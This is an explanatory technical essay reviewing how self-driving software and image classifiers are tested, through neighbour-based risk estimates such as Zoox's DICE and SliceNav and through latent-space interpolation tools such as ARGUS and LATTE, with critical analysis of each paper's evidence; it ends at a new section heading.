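A company that operates self-driving cars can replay its recordings of real situations in a simulator to test a new version of its software. This avoids setting scene parameters by hand or computing weighted combinations of neighbours, but running every recording is expensive. *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (Farid, Schleede and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the robotaxi company Zoox, gives an example. To check that a car breaks a safety rule at most once in 50,000 miles, a developer might simulate ten times that distance. At 35 miles per hour, this takes about 14,300 hours and costs $23,200 on rented computers. Farid and colleagues estimate a total of roughly $93,000 for each software change, which would match four service areas at $23,200 each.

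Testers can save money by replaying only some of the recordings and estimating the risk in the others from their neighbours. Let eᵢ be 1 if the software failed in tested situation i and 0 if it passed. The simplest estimate for an untested situation is then

ê = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

This formula resembles the one for an expected answer, but it combines the software's failures instead of the correct answers. It predicts how likely the software is to fail and does not provide a reference answer to compare an output with. The neighbours are tested cases, which the network need not have been trained on.

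### How Zoox groups similar situations

A *masked autoencoder* is a network trained to reconstruct hidden parts of its input. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, so nobody has to label the data. Farid and colleagues trained one on 14 million 10-second driving snippets. Errors in reconstructing the state of the car itself, the other road users, the traffic lights and the road counted equally. A network can reconstruct the hidden path of a car near a junction more accurately if it has learned that cars stop at red lights.

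To compare snippets, the researchers averaged the numbers representing the car itself over the 10 seconds, which gave each snippet an embedding of 64 numbers. They left out the numbers for other road users because the car's own movement depends closely on what is around it. Snippets with similar embeddings tended to show similar driving, so the researchers could sort them into clusters.

*AXE* (2026) describes a similar check on another learned scene space. The five scenes nearest to a chosen one, at distances of about 0.08 to 0.12, resembled it in road layout, the bend in the car's path and the number of objects. The farthest scenes, at distances above 1.8, were clearly different. This is encouraging, but similar scenes can still have different outcomes, as with the autopilot that crashed at 10 metres and was safe at 7.5 and 12.5.

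These embeddings are better suited to finding neighbours than to building new cases. *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graph* (2025) also groups driving scenarios by a learned embedding, but leaves smooth interpolation between clusters as a goal for future work.

### Difficulty scores and simulated collisions

Farid and colleagues then froze the trained network and added a small network that scores the difficulty of a snippet from 0 to 1. They trained it on 80,000 snippets, half of which had ended in a collision when replayed. Snippets that the frozen network represents in similar ways will usually get similar scores, so the method works much like an estimate from neighbours.

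The score is not the probability of a collision, because collisions are much rarer in practice than in the training data. For the final test, the researchers replayed 800,000 other snippets, about 50,000 miles of driving, and found 1,300 collisions, or one in every 615 snippets. Even if the score were perfectly calibrated on the balanced training data, a score of 0.9 would mean a collision probability of only about 1.4 per cent in this set.

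They had replayed every snippet, so they could count how many collisions each selection method would have found. A random tenth of the snippets contains 130 collisions on average. Running the most difficult snippets first found the most collisions for a given number of simulations, but it missed 8 per cent of the clusters entirely.

Their preferred method, DICE, is a compromise. It adds the difficulty score to the embedding as one more coordinate and clusters the snippets again. It then repeatedly picks a cluster, with a probability proportional to

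K₀ + average difficulty in the cluster

and runs a random snippet from it. The constant K₀ limits the influence of difficulty. With K₀ = 1, the most difficult cluster is at most twice as likely to be picked as the easiest. DICE covered every cluster well.

Farid and colleagues report the comparison as curves and don't summarise the saving in one figure. If a developer needed only a tenth of the simulations, the $93,000 in their example would fall to $9,300.

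Testers can also use DICE to estimate the total number of collisions. If a cluster has 10,000 snippets and the tester runs 500 of them at random and sees two collisions, the estimate for the cluster is 40. Testers can't estimate the total this way if they run only the most difficult snippets, because those are not representative of the rest.

The difficulty score is based on collisions that earlier software had in a particular simulator. Farid and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest retraining on recent data. A new version may fail in situations that the old one handled well, and those are the failures a tester most needs to find after a change.

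### SliceNav: scoring conditions that nobody has tested

Aich, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *What to Test Next*, apply the idea to driving vision-language models, which take a picture or video of a road and a question about it, and answer in words. A failure is a wrong answer, such as overlooking a hazard, not a collision. In their system, SliceNav, a language model interprets a developer's request, but a fixed formula, SliceScorer, ranks the conditions to test.

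A *slice* in SliceNav is one combination of eight conditions:

| Condition | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4 | foggy, rainy |
| Sky | 2 | clear, cloudy |
| Time | 2 | day, night |
| Surroundings | 4 | highway, construction |
| Road surface | 3 | dry, wet |
| Road type | 2 | intersection or not |
| Traffic | 2 | sparse, dense |
| Kind of question | 5 | hazard assessment |

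Multiplying the numbers gives 3,840 slices. The initial test set has 2,950 examples, with at least 10 in each slice it covers, so it covers at most 295 slices and leaves more than 92 per cent without a test result.

To find the neighbours of an untested slice, SliceScorer uses a text encoder to turn each slice's description into an embedding, which lets it treat "fog" and "heavy fog" as related. It then takes the five most similar tested slices, leaving out any with a similarity below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, a network may not treat the pictures in two slices as similar just because their descriptions are.

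The score of an untested slice s is

φ(s) = (1 − E)² · (1 + ε̂)

The first factor favours rare conditions. E is an estimate of how common the slice is:

E = (P₁ · P₂ · … · P₈)^0.6

Each P is the share of test examples with that slice's value for one condition. Before dividing, SliceScorer adds 1 to the count of every value, so a value with no examples doesn't make the product zero. Multiplying the shares assumes the conditions are independent. This is wrong for rain and wet roads, but Aich and colleagues consider the assumption good enough for setting priorities.

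The second factor depends on the neighbours' failures. SliceScorer multiplies each neighbour's similarity by its error rate, and ε̂ is the largest of these products, capped at 0.8.

In one run, SliceNav put this slice at the top of its list: a question about hazards on a rainy night with a cloudy sky, in the suburbs, at a wet intersection with sparse traffic. The counts and error rates in this example are invented. If 99 of 1,000 test examples are rainy, the share for rain is (99 + 1)/(1,000 + 4), or about 0.10. If the other seven shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.25, 0.15, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the product of all eight is 0.000015, so E is 0.0013 and the rarity factor is 0.997.

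Suppose the five neighbours each differ from the slice in one condition:

| Difference | Similarity | Error rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense traffic | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| snow on the road | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| day | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| no intersection | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| highway | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The largest product is 0.54, so the score is 0.997 · 1.54 = 1.54. An average weighted by similarity would have given a risk of only 0.34. Taking the maximum is more cautious because successes elsewhere can't cancel out a bad result nearby.

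The rarity factor hardly affects the ranking. It is still 0.92 for a slice whose shares multiply to 0.005, which is more than 300 times as common as the one above, while the neighbour factor can range from 1 to 1.8. This fits the tests in which Aich and colleagues removed one factor at a time. The neighbour factor alone gave almost the same results as the full formula, while rarity alone gave worse results.

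### Does the ranking find failures?

Aich and colleagues tested the models WiseAD, DriveMM and Cosmos-Reason2-2B. They assembled about 329,000 further examples, had a language model judge the answers, and used the resulting error rates as ground truth. For a list of K recommended slices, *regret* is the average error rate of the K worst slices minus that of the recommended ones, so lower is better.

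The comparison uses adapted versions of two earlier methods, SliceFinder and SliceLine, neither of which uses tested neighbours. The adapted SliceFinder estimates how much each condition raises the error rate on its own and adds up the effects. The adapted SliceLine looks for combinations of conditions with many errors, such as fog at night, and applies each combination's score to every slice that matches it.

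| Model | K | SliceScorer | SliceFinder | SliceLine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiseAD | 500 | 0.562 | 0.510 | 0.515 |
| WiseAD | 1,000 | 0.385 | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| DriveMM | 500 | 0.349 | 0.319 | 0.288 |
| DriveMM | 1,000 | 0.211 | 0.181 | 0.154 |
| Cosmos | 500 | 0.485 | 0.442 | 0.392 |
| Cosmos | 1,000 | 0.311 | 0.245 | 0.252 |

SliceScorer had the highest regret in all six comparisons. Aich and colleagues reply that they want lists that are both risky and varied, and SliceScorer's lists were more varied in five of the six. But for a tester who mainly wants to find failures with a limited budget, adding up the effects of single conditions worked better than looking at tested neighbours.

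The paper instead emphasises that SliceScorer reduced regret by 65 per cent on DriveMM and 71 per cent on Cosmos compared with SliceFinder. Those figures are for K = 5,000, but there are only 3,840 slices in total. A list of that length has room for every untested slice, so the result is poor evidence that SliceScorer ranks them better.

The reference error rates are uncertain too, because other AI models labelled the conditions in the pictures and wrote some of the questions and answers. When four experts checked 100 examples, pairs of them agreed on 83 per cent of judgments, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.24.

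SliceNav can also add new conditions, such as tunnels or dusk, which increases the number of slices to more than 91 million. With these added, SliceScorer's regret was almost the same as that of random choice (for example, 0.353 compared with 0.356 for WiseAD with K = 5,000). The 329,000 examples can cover at most 0.4 per cent of these slices, so this comparison is weak evidence about any method.

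The formula has the advantage of giving the same ranking every time. When Aich and colleagues asked a language model alone for recommendations, repeated answers to the same request overlapped by 3 per cent on average, compared with 96 per cent for SliceNav.

The tester also needs pictures of the chosen slice. In one run, SliceNav found that 225 of 240 foggy-highway slices were untested, but the pictures it retrieved covered only two slices. In another, it generated one picture for each of ten recommended slices, and Cosmos got every multiple-choice question wrong on the eight night slices. That fits the prediction, but one picture per slice is very little evidence, and there was no comparison with slices that SliceNav had ranked low.

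### Labelling recordings with SCOUT

Counting tested and untested conditions requires labels for every recording. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that produces these labels by reusing features a self-driving car has already computed from its sensors. The network predicts which of 68 kinds of conflict a scene contains, such as another car turning across the self-driving car's path. It doesn't predict whether the self-driving car will fail.

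Yildiz and colleagues trained a large vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes, then used it to label 80,000 more to train SCOUT. The large model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms, was 0.84 (1 is perfect), and SCOUT's was 0.80. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, the large model took 69.4 seconds, and a person took 10 to 15 minutes.

For a tester looking for gaps, SCOUT's false alarms matter more than the conflicts it misses. A false alarm can make a kind of conflict seem covered when no recording contains it, while a missed conflict only leads to an unnecessary test. SCOUT's average precision was 0.82, so nearly a fifth of the conflicts it reported were not in the recordings.

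### Why a low estimate does not show that a case is safe

A tester can use any of these estimates to decide what to run next. A wrong estimate then means wasting a test or finding a failure later. It is much riskier to skip testing a scenario altogether because its estimate is low.

In SliceNav, even a neighbour with a perfect record may not be safe. A slice needs only 10 examples, and if the network gets all ten right, its true error rate on that slice could still be up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Aich and colleagues warn developers not to treat SliceScorer as a guarantee of safety.

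Learned predictors have a similar weakness. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes a network that predicts how critical a traffic situation is. The network reached 89 per cent precision on new scenarios, meaning that 89 per cent of the situations it flagged were really critical. Precision does not measure how many critical situations the network failed to flag.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*, measured how far a neighbour-based estimate can be from the truth. They estimated a vehicle's crash rate from at most 20 tests. Each test represented the scenarios closer to it than to any other test and was weighted by how often those scenarios occur on real roads. They used four simple driver models to help choose the tests in advance.

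In a simulation where another car cuts in, the crash rate estimated from 20 tests was off by an average of 0.85 crashes per 1,000 cut-ins, half the error from evenly spread tests. But the true rate was only 0.30 per 1,000, so the average error was almost three times the true rate.

Their basic error bound assumes that the vehicle behaves like a mixture of the four driver models. The models' crash rates ranged from 0.46 to 4.9 per 1,000, so no mixture could have the tested vehicle's rate of 0.30. A follow-up, *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024), uses such models to learn the similarity measure and reports an error bound that is acceptable in practice, again at a limited confidence level.

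### Failures surrounded by successes

The most serious objection to neighbour-based estimates is that they miss isolated failures. If the software passes in every neighbouring situation, the estimated risk is zero even if the software fails somewhere in between. For example, Inception-v3 failed on a single scene but answered correctly on all the scenes around it.

SliceScorer would put such a slice near the bottom of its list. If all five neighbours have an error rate of zero, the score is at most 1, while a rare slice with one bad neighbour can reach 1.8. The 1 in the neighbour factor keeps the slice on the list, but with a small budget the tester will never test it. *RCG* (2025), a method for creating dangerous traffic scenarios, scores candidates by their average distance to the nearest known unsafe scenarios, so it also depends on failures already found.

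Li, Yang and colleagues partly address this problem. Before choosing a test, they use the driver models to check whether its result would differ from the results in the scenarios it represents. A large difference counts against the test. This check can reveal an isolated failure if a driver model fails in the same scenario, but the driver models are simple formulas and are unlikely to share a neural network's unusual failures.

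Farid and colleagues address the problem by still sampling from every cluster, including the easy ones, which gives them some chance of finding a rare, isolated failure. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 snippets contains one collision and the tester runs 500 at random. The tester has a 95 per cent chance of missing the collision and estimating that the cluster contains none. If the sample includes it, the estimate is 20. The estimate is correct on average over many samples, but a tester who takes only one will probably see no collision.

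Random tests at least give an upper limit on how common failures are. If about 1,840 random snippets from a large cluster produce no collision, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that collisions there are rarer than one in 615, the overall rate in the Zoox data. But if only one snippet in a cluster of 10,000 produces a collision, 1,840 random tests would miss it 82 per cent of the time.

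## Image classifiers: generating test images between known ones

A tester who finds a gap between recorded cases may have no recording that fills it. For photographs of animals or street signs, there is usually no simulator either. A generative model can produce the missing image. The tester encodes two known images as points in a latent space, picks a point between them and decodes it into a new image.

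### From an image to a latent point and back

Training adjusts an autoencoder's encoder E and decoder D, without using labels, to reduce the squared difference between an image x and its reconstruction:

‖x − D(E(x))‖²

In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) encode 784-pixel images of handwritten digits as lists of 400 numbers. Because the lists are shorter than the images, the encoder has to rely on what the training images have in common.

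In a plain autoencoder, training never covers the points between the encoded images, so the decoder may output anything there. A variational autoencoder reduces this problem with noise. Its encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ for each number, and the decoder receives

z = μ + σ · ε

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The decoder must therefore reconstruct the image from a whole cloud of points around μ. A second term in the training loss pulls all the clouds toward the same central region, which leaves fewer gaps between them. The midpoint of two images is then likely to lie in a region that training has covered.

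Kang and colleagues compare two ways of mixing images i₀ and i₁, where t runs from 0 to 1:

- in pixels: (1 − t) i₀ + t i₁
- in the latent space: D((1 − t) E(i₀) + t E(i₁))

In their examples, the pixel average lays one digit over the other, like the two transparent cars in the averaged road picture. The decoded mixtures look more like single digits.

Decoded images can still show a milder form of double exposure. Where the clouds of several images overlap, the same point can represent any of them, and the output with the smallest expected squared error is their average, which looks blurred. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues got blurred images for all of CIFAR-100 and could not test a classifier on it.

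An autoencoder can change an image even when reconstructing it without interpolation. Kang and colleagues found that autoencoders with very small latent spaces reconstructed an unusual 7 as a 3, a 9 or a 4. On small photographs from ten ImageNet classes, their classifier was right for 67.4 per cent of the originals, 59.5 per cent of the reconstructions from a large autoencoder, and 32.6 per cent of those from a simple one.

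### Rounding to a codebook

A vector-quantised autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, uses rounding instead of noise. Its encoder typically turns an image into a small grid of vectors, each describing one part of the image. Training also produces a *codebook*, a fixed list of vectors called codes. The quantiser replaces each vector z in the grid with the nearest code:

z_q = the code c with the smallest ‖z − c‖²

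The decoder receives only codes. Besides the reconstruction error, the training loss has one term that moves the codes toward the encoder's vectors and another that keeps the encoder's vectors close to the codes.

With rounding, positions in the grid change in steps, and at different points in the interpolation. Suppose the codes are the whole numbers, and one position has the value 3 for the first image and 6 for the second. At 10 per cent of the way, the value is 3.3 and rounds back to 3. At 30 per cent, it is 3.9 and rounds to 4. Another position, with the values 3 and 4, does not change until halfway. The image at 30 per cent is therefore decoded from a grid in which some positions have changed and others have not. This rounded grid need not be a convex combination of the two latent points.

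Rounding ensures that the decoder receives only codes it was trained on, but they may be in a combination that did not occur in training. A 7 by 7 grid with 512 codes has 512⁴⁹ possible combinations, a number with 133 digits. Still, the rounding seems to help. When Duan and colleagues compared autoencoders for LATTE, all three vector-quantised versions produced images statistically closer to real ones than a plain variational autoencoder did.

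### ARGUS: a short step toward another class

The LATTE researchers had already built a similar tool called ARGUS, which Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025) present in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*. ARGUS encodes an original image and an image of another class, and mixes the two:

z = (1 − λ) z_original + λ z_other

It then rounds z to the codebook, decodes it and gives the result to the classifier. The researchers set λ to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, so most of the mixture always came from the original.

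To make the results look real, they trained the autoencoder together with two discriminators, networks trained to distinguish originals from mixtures. One took latent points as input and the other took decoded images. The autoencoder's loss fell when the discriminators classified mixtures as originals. After training, the tool runs without the discriminators. In a test on CIFAR-10, training without them lowered the similarity between generated and original images from 0.82 to 0.70 on SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images.

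However, the discriminators test only whether an image looks like an original, not whether it looks like the particular original it was made from. If ARGUS turned a 4 into a flawless 9, the image discriminator would have no basis for rejecting it.

For each dataset, the researchers took ten original images and mixed each with 30,000 others. The table gives the share of mixtures that the network misclassified, with the SSIM in brackets:

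| λ | MNIST, LeNet-4 | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | ImageNet, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.5% (0.99) | 29.4% (0.92) | 36.6% (0.90) |
| 0.2 | 32.2% (0.91) | 40.0% (0.82) | 49.2% (0.75) |
| 0.3 | 45.6% (0.86) | 48.0% (0.66) | 62.8% (0.58) |

The best of four earlier methods, ADAPT, reached 18.0 per cent with ResNet50. These methods alter pixels directly.

The ARGUS results start at λ = 0.1. Without a run at λ = 0, readers cannot tell how many of the errors come from passing the image through the autoencoder. The error rates also depend on the assumption that the original image's label is correct for every mixture.

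A retraining experiment gives some indirect support for the labels. Adding 1,000 generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set raised ResNet18's accuracy from 85.2 to 88.0 per cent at λ = 0.3, while adding 1,000 real images raised it only to 85.7. A gain would be surprising if most of the labels were wrong. But the added images made up only 2 per cent of the training set, so a fair number of wrong labels could have gone unnoticed.

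### LATTE: one seed and thousands of anchors

LATTE, from June 2026, drops the discriminators and keeps the interpolation. It works as follows:

1. Choose an image that the network classifies correctly, the *seed*, and encode it.
2. Choose another class at random and then a random image from that class, the *anchor*. Encode it too.
3. Divide the straight line from seed to anchor into ten equal steps and move E steps along it, to z = z_seed + (E/10)(z_anchor − z_seed).
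4. Round z to the codebook and decode it.
5. Run the network on the decoded image and record a failure if its prediction differs from the one for the seed.

Before rounding, Duan and colleagues' formula gives the same point as ARGUS with λ = E/10, although they stress that the anchor only supplies a direction. They used three steps by default and at most five, because the images became too similar to the anchor beyond that.

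The comparison used 100 seeds per network, 10,000 tests per seed and ten repetitions of the whole experiment. The two competing tools also work in a latent space, but they search it step by step. SINVAD, from Kang and colleagues, uses a variational autoencoder and looks for the closest point to the seed where the prediction changes. Mimicry uses StyleGAN, a generator that builds an image in layers from coarse to fine, and looks for images that the network scores about equally for two classes.

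| Dataset and network | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 612 | 4,062 | 4,802 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 942 | 5,614 | 6,137 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |

LATTE was also the fastest. With LeNet-4, it took 8.7 seconds for 10,000 tests, compared with 11.8 for SINVAD and 38.3 for Mimicry. LATTE can decode images in large batches because no test depends on the result of an earlier one.

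Comparing the methods by failure count favors LATTE over its rivals. SINVAD searches for images as close as possible to the seed, so its objective does not reward finding many different failures farther away.

LATTE found at least one failure for every seed, but this is weak evidence against a network. If one anchor in 1,000 led to an image whose correct label had changed, even a perfect network would appear to fail about ten times per seed. Duan and colleagues use seed coverage only to check that the failures are not concentrated on a few seeds.

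### Failures per 10,000 tests or per million?

The paper doesn't state how many tests its failure counts cover, so the failure rate is unclear. One repetition has 100 seeds with 10,000 tests each, or a million tests. The paper defines the failure count as the total number of tests with a changed prediction, and by that definition 2,982 failures would be a rate of 0.3 per cent. But it gives running times per 10,000 tests, so the failure counts may be averages per seed, which would make the rate 29.8 per cent.

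The ARGUS results suggest that the higher rate is correct. At λ = 0.3, which matches LATTE's default of three steps, the ARGUS paper reports error rates of 55.13 per cent for VGG16, 48.02 for ResNet18, 61.37 for VGG19 and 62.84 for ResNet50. LATTE's counts for these networks are 5,513, 4,802, 6,137 and 6,284, which match those rates exactly if the counts are per 10,000 tests.

This agreement is odd because the two experiments are supposed to differ. ARGUS used ten originals per dataset and 50 ImageNet classes, while LATTE used 100 seeds and all 1,000 classes. The networks seem to differ too, since one paper reports an accuracy of 85.2 per cent for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and the other reports 88.3. LATTE's failure counts also varied between repetitions, with standard deviations of 143 to 218 for these four networks, so independent experiments would be very unlikely to match exactly four times.

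For LeNet-5 on MNIST at the default setting, the LATTE paper reports 2,875 failures in its main results but more than 4,300 in its test of different step sizes. ARGUS's rate was 43.75 per cent.

The explanation may be simple, such as the reuse of earlier results, but the LATTE paper does not give one. Until it is clear where the numbers come from, the two papers should not count as separate evidence. LATTE's lead over Mimicry is also uncertain, because the two methods may not have been run on the same seeds.

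### Two networks, one image

In a second experiment, Duan and colleagues compared two networks on the same generated image and counted disagreements. They started from seeds on which both networks agreed. Here the total is clearly 10,000 tests per dataset:

| Dataset | Best earlier method | LATTE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 718 | 2,756 |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 2,696 | 4,726 |
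| SVHN (house numbers) | 2,463 | 4,991 |

The two MNIST networks correctly classify 99.04 and 98.67 per cent of the ordinary test images. They can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so they disagree on at most 0.96 + 1.33 = 2.29 per cent of those images. On LATTE's images, they disagreed 27.6 per cent of the time, at least twelve times as often.

A disagreement between the networks proves that one of them is wrong only if the generated image has exactly one correct label. When an image is halfway between a 4 and a 9, neither answer is clearly wrong. The disagreements therefore show that LATTE generates images that are hard for these networks, but not whether people would find them easy.

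### Somewhere on the path, the right answer changes

The ARGUS paper calls a changed prediction a misclassification. LATTE more cautiously treats it as a sign of instability. This caution is necessary because even a perfect network must change its prediction somewhere on the path from an image of a 4 to an image of a 9.

Suppose the point where the correct label changes is normally distributed, with a mean halfway along the path and a standard deviation of 15 per cent of the path's length. At three steps out of ten, the label has already changed on about 9 per cent of the paths, so a perfect network would show about 900 "failures" in 10,000 tests. At five steps it would show 5,000. These figures are invented. Without the real ones, a tester cannot tell how many of the 2,982 failures for LeNet-4 are errors.

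The rule also misses errors of the opposite kind. If the image has become a clear 9 and the network still outputs "4", the test passes because the prediction hasn't changed.

A path between two images may have no single point where the correct label changes, because the images along part of it can be unrecognisable as any digit. Formal methods can determine a network's output at every point on a path, but they too need another source for the correct labels.

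### What semantic drift can measure

Duan and colleagues address the problem with a measure of semantic drift. They pass the seed and the generated image through DINOv2, a network that learned to represent pictures without using labels. If u and v are the two embeddings, the drift is

1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them.

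| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.066 |
| SINVAD | 0.135 | 0.124 | 0.093 |
| Mimicry | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.114 |

LATTE has the lowest drift on all three datasets. However, drift varies a lot between images, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 throughout, so many of LATTE's images drifted farther than a typical SINVAD image.

A low drift means that DINOv2 represents the two images similarly, but their labels may still differ. Closing the gap at the top of a 4 with one short stroke can make it a 9, while thickening every stroke changes far more of the image and leaves it a 4. Any measure of overall similarity can therefore rate the 9 as closer to the seed than the thick 4.

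The drift values would be easier to interpret if a tester also measured the drift between pairs of real 4s and between real 4s and real 9s. If the two distributions barely overlapped, a drift of 0.112 might be good evidence about the label. But it would be almost worthless as evidence if two real 4s were typically 0.20 apart and a 4 and a 9 were 0.22 apart. LATTE's evaluation includes no such comparison.

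The drift does help with choosing the step size. It rose steadily between one and five steps, reaching about 0.29 on MNIST, while the number of failures levelled off after three or four. Going farther finds few additional failures and produces images that resemble the seed less.

Duan and colleagues also measured how unsure the networks were on MNIST. The networks spread their confidence over more classes on LATTE's images than on the other methods' images. This could be because LATTE found weak spots in the networks or because the images themselves were ambiguous.

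### What people see in the images

LATTE's evaluation includes no human check of the labels. For ARGUS, ten people ranked generated images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 by similarity to their originals, but they were not asked what the images showed. They preferred ARGUS's images to those of the four earlier methods at every value of λ.

Kang and colleagues did ask, with about 300 participants for digits and as many for letters. They used SINVAD to move 100 images of each kind to the network's boundary between two classes. They also made images at the same boundary with two standard adversarial attacks. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much each image looked like the original class and how much it looked like the other one. The confusion score was

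5 − |rating for the other class − rating for the original class|

so an image that looked equally like both scored 5. Of the four versions of each image (the real one, SINVAD's and the two attacked ones), SINVAD's was the most confusing for 55 per cent of the digits and 58 per cent of the letters.

This result is a success for Kang and colleagues, who wanted to show that their latent space matches human perception. An image between a 7 and a 9 in such a space should confuse people as well as networks. The result is a problem for a tester who wants to prove that the network is wrong, because people are often also unsure about images at the point where the network changes its answer.

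LATTE does not stop at the network's boundary, so its images may be more or less ambiguous than SINVAD's. Its lower drift on MNIST suggests they are less ambiguous, but the evidence is weak because individual images vary so much.

The most direct way to check whether the failures are real errors is to show people a random sample of them, without the seed, and ask them to name the class or answer "unclear". A failure counts as a real error only if most people name the seed's class. If that happened for 60 of 100 images, the share of real errors among all failures would be between about 50 and 70 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A second sample, from tests that passed, would show how often the network missed a real change.

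Testers can also use ambiguous images without correct labels to compare networks. Kang and colleagues swapped some training labels between pairs of classes that networks rarely confuse, such as 0 and 1. They counted how often SINVAD could turn an image of one class into an image that the network assigned to the other. For MNIST, this rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of swapped labels when that share was at most 10 per cent. The ordinary test error had a correlation of only 0.53.

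### Truncation: more valid images, less variety

Merabishvili and colleagues checked the labels of generated images in a study from February 2026. Their question was whether *truncation*, a common way of making generated images more realistic, also makes better tests. It moves the latent code w of an image toward the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Truncation with ψ = 1 leaves the code unchanged. With ψ = 0.6, the new code is 60 per cent the old one and 40 per cent the average, so truncation is itself a convex combination.

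The researchers generated images with StyleGAN and mixed each with the code of a rival class, looking for the smallest weight that changed the network's prediction. They kept an image only if its similarity to its source met an SSIM threshold of 0.95, and collected 25 images for each setting. Two people who did not know how the images had been made then judged whether each was a valid example of the source class. If it was, the changed prediction was a real error.

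The table shows the number of real errors among the 25 images and their variety, measured by LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is higher for more varied images.

| Setting | MNIST: real errors | Variety | CIFAR-10: real errors | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ = 1.0 | 11 | 0.194 | 13 | 0.424 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 16 | 0.215 | 16 | 0.400 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 17 | 0.383 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 17 | 0.143 | 16 | 0.338 |
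| adaptive | 15 | 0.252 | 13 | 0.421 |

Without truncation, 14 of the 25 changed predictions on MNIST were not confirmed errors, even though every image had passed the similarity filter. Some of the source images were already poor, because StyleGAN had generated them too. The filter can't detect this because it only compares an image with its source. On Fashion-MNIST, the assessors accepted at least 22 of 25 images at every setting, so the share of real errors found on one dataset is weak evidence about the share on another.

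Moderate truncation gave the most real errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the samples are small. The increase from 13 to 17 on CIFAR-10 could easily be due to chance. The increase from 11 to 20 on MNIST is more convincing, although ψ = 0.6 was the best of six values.

In the adaptive setting, the researchers lowered ψ separately for each image until the image was usable. On MNIST, this took about 11 starting images per real error, compared with 23 at a fixed ψ of 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive setting took more starting images per real error than the fixed one, 20 compared with 9.

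The loss of variety matters especially when checking gaps in the training data. A rare case tends to be far from the average, and truncation moves it toward the common ones. The resulting image may have a clearer label because it no longer shows the situation the tester wanted to check.

### Changing an image without changing its label

A tester can interpolate without crossing between classes. Speth and colleagues use a conditional autoencoder, whose decoder receives the class label separately from the latent point. The label specifies the class, such as "stop sign", and the latent point is supposed to describe only properties such as brightness and size. A tester could mix the latent points of two stop signs and decode the result with the label "stop sign".

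Instead of mixing, Speth and colleagues search from a random latent point, moving it in 20 small steps in the direction that increases the classifier's loss while staying within a fixed distance of the start. On German traffic signs, the classifier failed on 76 per cent of the resulting images, compared with 8 per cent of images from random points. The failure rate was almost 100 per cent for the "bicycles crossing" sign but 16 per cent for "stop" and 3 per cent for "no entry", which both have very distinctive designs.

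These rates are accurate only if the decoder always draws an image of the intended class. This seems nearly true for random points on MNIST, since the classifier failed on only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of them. It is less certain after a search that favours images the classifier gets wrong, because the search also counts a misclassified image as a success when the decoder drew it badly.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes HyNeA, which generates test images with a diffusion model. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. For each test, HyNeA adjusts a small additional network until the finished image causes the desired failure. A failure counts only if the image keeps its correct label. Weissl and colleagues report that earlier methods that mix latent codes often leave visible distortions, and that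 people rated HyNeA's images up to 90 per cent more realistic. A realistic image may still not match its label, however, and the search needs access to the classifier's gradients. LATTE does not need this access.

Detect, the tool from *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, changes one latent feature at a time instead of mixing two whole images. If the network's output changes, Detect uses a vision-language model to judge whether the feature matters for the task. It gives the model the original image, the altered image and a mask marking the difference. Detect repeats this for several images and takes the majority answer.

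The colour of the sky should not affect the output of a network that detects cars. If it does, the network has learned a shortcut, and the altered image keeps its original label. If an edit removes the car, the output should change. Detect therefore needs one judgement per feature, on whether that feature should affect the output, whereas LATTE would need one per image. Detect can then add the altered images, with their labels, to the training data.

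The Detect study found different shortcuts in different kinds of network. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, tended to rely on local details that often occur together with the right answer. Transformers trained with weak supervision relied more on the surroundings. However, the method depends on the vision-language model. A majority vote removes some of the model's random mistakes, but if the model consistently misjudges a feature, every test that changes this feature gets the wrong label.

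## Proving behaviour along a whole path between two images

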